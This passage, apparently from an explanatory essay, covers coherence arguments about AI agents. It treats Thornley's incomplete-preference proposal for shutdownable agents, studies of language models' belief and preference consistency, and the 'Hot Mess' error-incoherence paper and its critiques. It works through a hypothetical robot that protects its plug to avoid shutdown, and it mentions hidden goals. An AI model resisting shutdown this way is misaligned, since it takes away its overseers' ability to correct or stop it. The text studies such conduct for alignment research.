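Thornley wants to keep the goals and change their structure. *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* (2024), a LessWrong survey of the debate, lists his idea that incomplete preferences can serve as an alignment strategy. He developed it into a proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent has ordinary preferences between courses of events that end in shutdown at the same time, but no preference between those that end in shutdown at different times.

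Suppose a chess robot's owners will unplug it at either noon or midnight. The robot prefers 11 wins by noon to 10, and 21 wins by midnight to 20. But it has no preference between any number of wins by noon and any number by midnight, just as Ivy has no preference between the piano and the month in Japan.

Indifference wouldn't be enough. If the robot were indifferent between 10 wins by noon and 20 by midnight, and also between 10 by noon and 21 by midnight, it would have to be indifferent between 20 and 21 wins by midnight. But it likes winning, so it prefers 21. A robot with complete and transitive preferences therefore can't both care about winning and be neutral between every noon outcome and every midnight outcome. Thornley's proposal depends on completeness being optional, as he argued in discussing the coherence theorems.

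The robot also has to make choices without knowing when it will be shut down. Suppose that if it leaves its plug alone, it is equally likely to run until noon and win 10 games or run until midnight and win 20. Protecting the plug would raise the chance of running until midnight to 99%, but the distraction would leave it with one fewer win in either case.

| | Wins if it stops at noon | Wins if it stops at midnight | Chance of midnight | Average wins |
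|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plug alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| Protect the plug | 9 | 19 | 99% | 18.9 |

Omohundro's robot protects the plug because 18.9 is more than 15. Thornley's robot instead compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and rejects any option that does worse at every time. Protecting the plug loses a game whether the robot stops at noon or at midnight, so Thornley's robot leaves the plug alone. Protecting the plug would also change the chances of each shutdown time, but that gives this robot no reason to do it.

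*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to train such agents. The agents moved around small grid worlds and collected coins. The reward for a run shrank if an agent kept choosing runs of the same length, so the agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively within each length. This is evidence about how simple agents behave, but it doesn't settle whether a random choice of length reflects a real gap in preference, or whether the pattern would hold in a large model with a detailed picture of the world.

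The proposal also leaves some dangers. A robot that doesn't resist shutdown can do harm before anyone shuts it down. It might also break its off switch by accident and have no special reason to repair it. The push Grace describes is another difficulty. Thornley's money-pump policy protects such a robot from wasteful trades, so the robot itself may have no reason to fill the gap in its preferences. But a company that loses money whenever its robot stops may prefer one that tries to keep running.

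### Measuring beliefs and preferences

Researchers can partly test these arguments on language models. Some studies measure whether a model's beliefs are consistent, which is what Cox's theorem is about, while others measure its preferences or behaviour.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2025 conference paper, Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured models' beliefs by asking for the probabilities of logically related events. They then calculated how much a trader could earn from the inconsistencies with a Dutch book. Forecasters that did better on the consistency checks also tended to be more accurate. The probability axioms don't guarantee this, since Colin would pass every such check.

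Sohaib Imran and colleagues tested updating in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, also from 2025. They gave models evidence in the prompt and checked whether the models' relative confidence in different hypotheses changed as much as Bayes' theorem requires, so the study bears on conditionalization as well as on probability. The models came from five families and had been through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger and more capable models came closer to the theorem.

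Both results support the second premise's claim about belief, if it is read as describing a tendency. They don't settle which output, if any, is the model's credence. The number a model states in words may differ from the probability it assigns to the next word. Davis's complaint about the numbers people give in psychology experiments also applies to machines.

*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, studies AI models' preferences. The researchers wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. The fit was better for more capable models, and circular preferences were rarer, occurring in less than 1% of the cases checked in the largest models. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility.

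This is direct evidence for something like the second premise in language models, and it surprised people who had assumed such answers were mostly noise. But it covers only stated preferences, and a model whose answers favor one outcome may do nothing to bring it about when it has the chance.

The method also can't easily detect incomplete preferences. If a model has no preference between two outcomes but must name one, it may name whichever comes first. Its answers then split evenly when averaged over both orders, which looks like indifference. Thornley's test with an extra dollar could distinguish incomplete preferences from indifference, because the dollar should change the answers of an indifferent model but not those of a model like Ivy.

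### The "hot mess" experiments

A third kind of study looks at behaviour. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by acting inconsistently. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts:

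error = bias² + variance

Their measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16. Its average answer is 10, so all of its error is variance, and its error-incoherence is 1.

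The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The team usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On all the tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

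Harder questions take longer, so this could reflect difficulty alone. To check, the team split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This controls for difficulty, but not for everything. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the wrong answers look plausible, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models.

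The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The team interprets this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

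Averaging several answers helped. With 320 answers per question from o4-mini, the variance of an average was inversely proportional to the number of answers in it, as statistical theory predicts. An agent acting in the world can rarely take an action 32 times and keep the average.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They also warn that a badly chosen training objective could produce consistent errors that come to dominate as models improve, which they think makes research on such objectives more important.

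Within days, RobertM (2026) published a critique on LessWrong titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He accepted that the paper could honestly have reported a result about task length, but objected to its claims about model size. He wrote that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

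His more basic objection was to the measure. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever goes wrong, but its error-incoherence is almost 1. A rock is perfectly coherent by the same measure. He saw no reason for a high incoherence score to reassure anyone that a very capable system won't pursue goals of its own. He also pointed out that a small network's failure to follow the optimiser is a lack of ability, which tells us little about what a capable system would try to do.

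One of the paper's authors agreed with some of these points, saying that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The author also accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" and describes larger systems as "sometimes" more incoherent. Another critique, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the finding is more important than the paper suggests, but that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

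RobertM is right that this measure has little to do with the first premise. Error-incoherence compares an AI's results with what the tester wanted, while a dominated strategy is a failure by the agent's own standards. Suppose a multiple-choice test has three options and Una, the expected-utility maximiser, has her own reasons to avoid the correct one. If she likes the other two equally and tosses a coin between them, a quarter of her squared error is variance, although she has made no mistake by her own standards. The diner who pays a penny to swap his pizza in a circle, in exactly the same way every time, scores 0, although his strategy is dominated.

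The experiments do bear on the argument from training, which predicts that systems will learn to pursue results steadily over long tasks. The models of summer 2025 became less consistent on longer tasks, which is some evidence that such steadiness didn't come automatically with ability. It is weaker evidence about later models, since developers are training for reliability on long tasks. Every task also had a correct answer that the tester knew, so the tasks could not reveal whether a model had a hidden goal.
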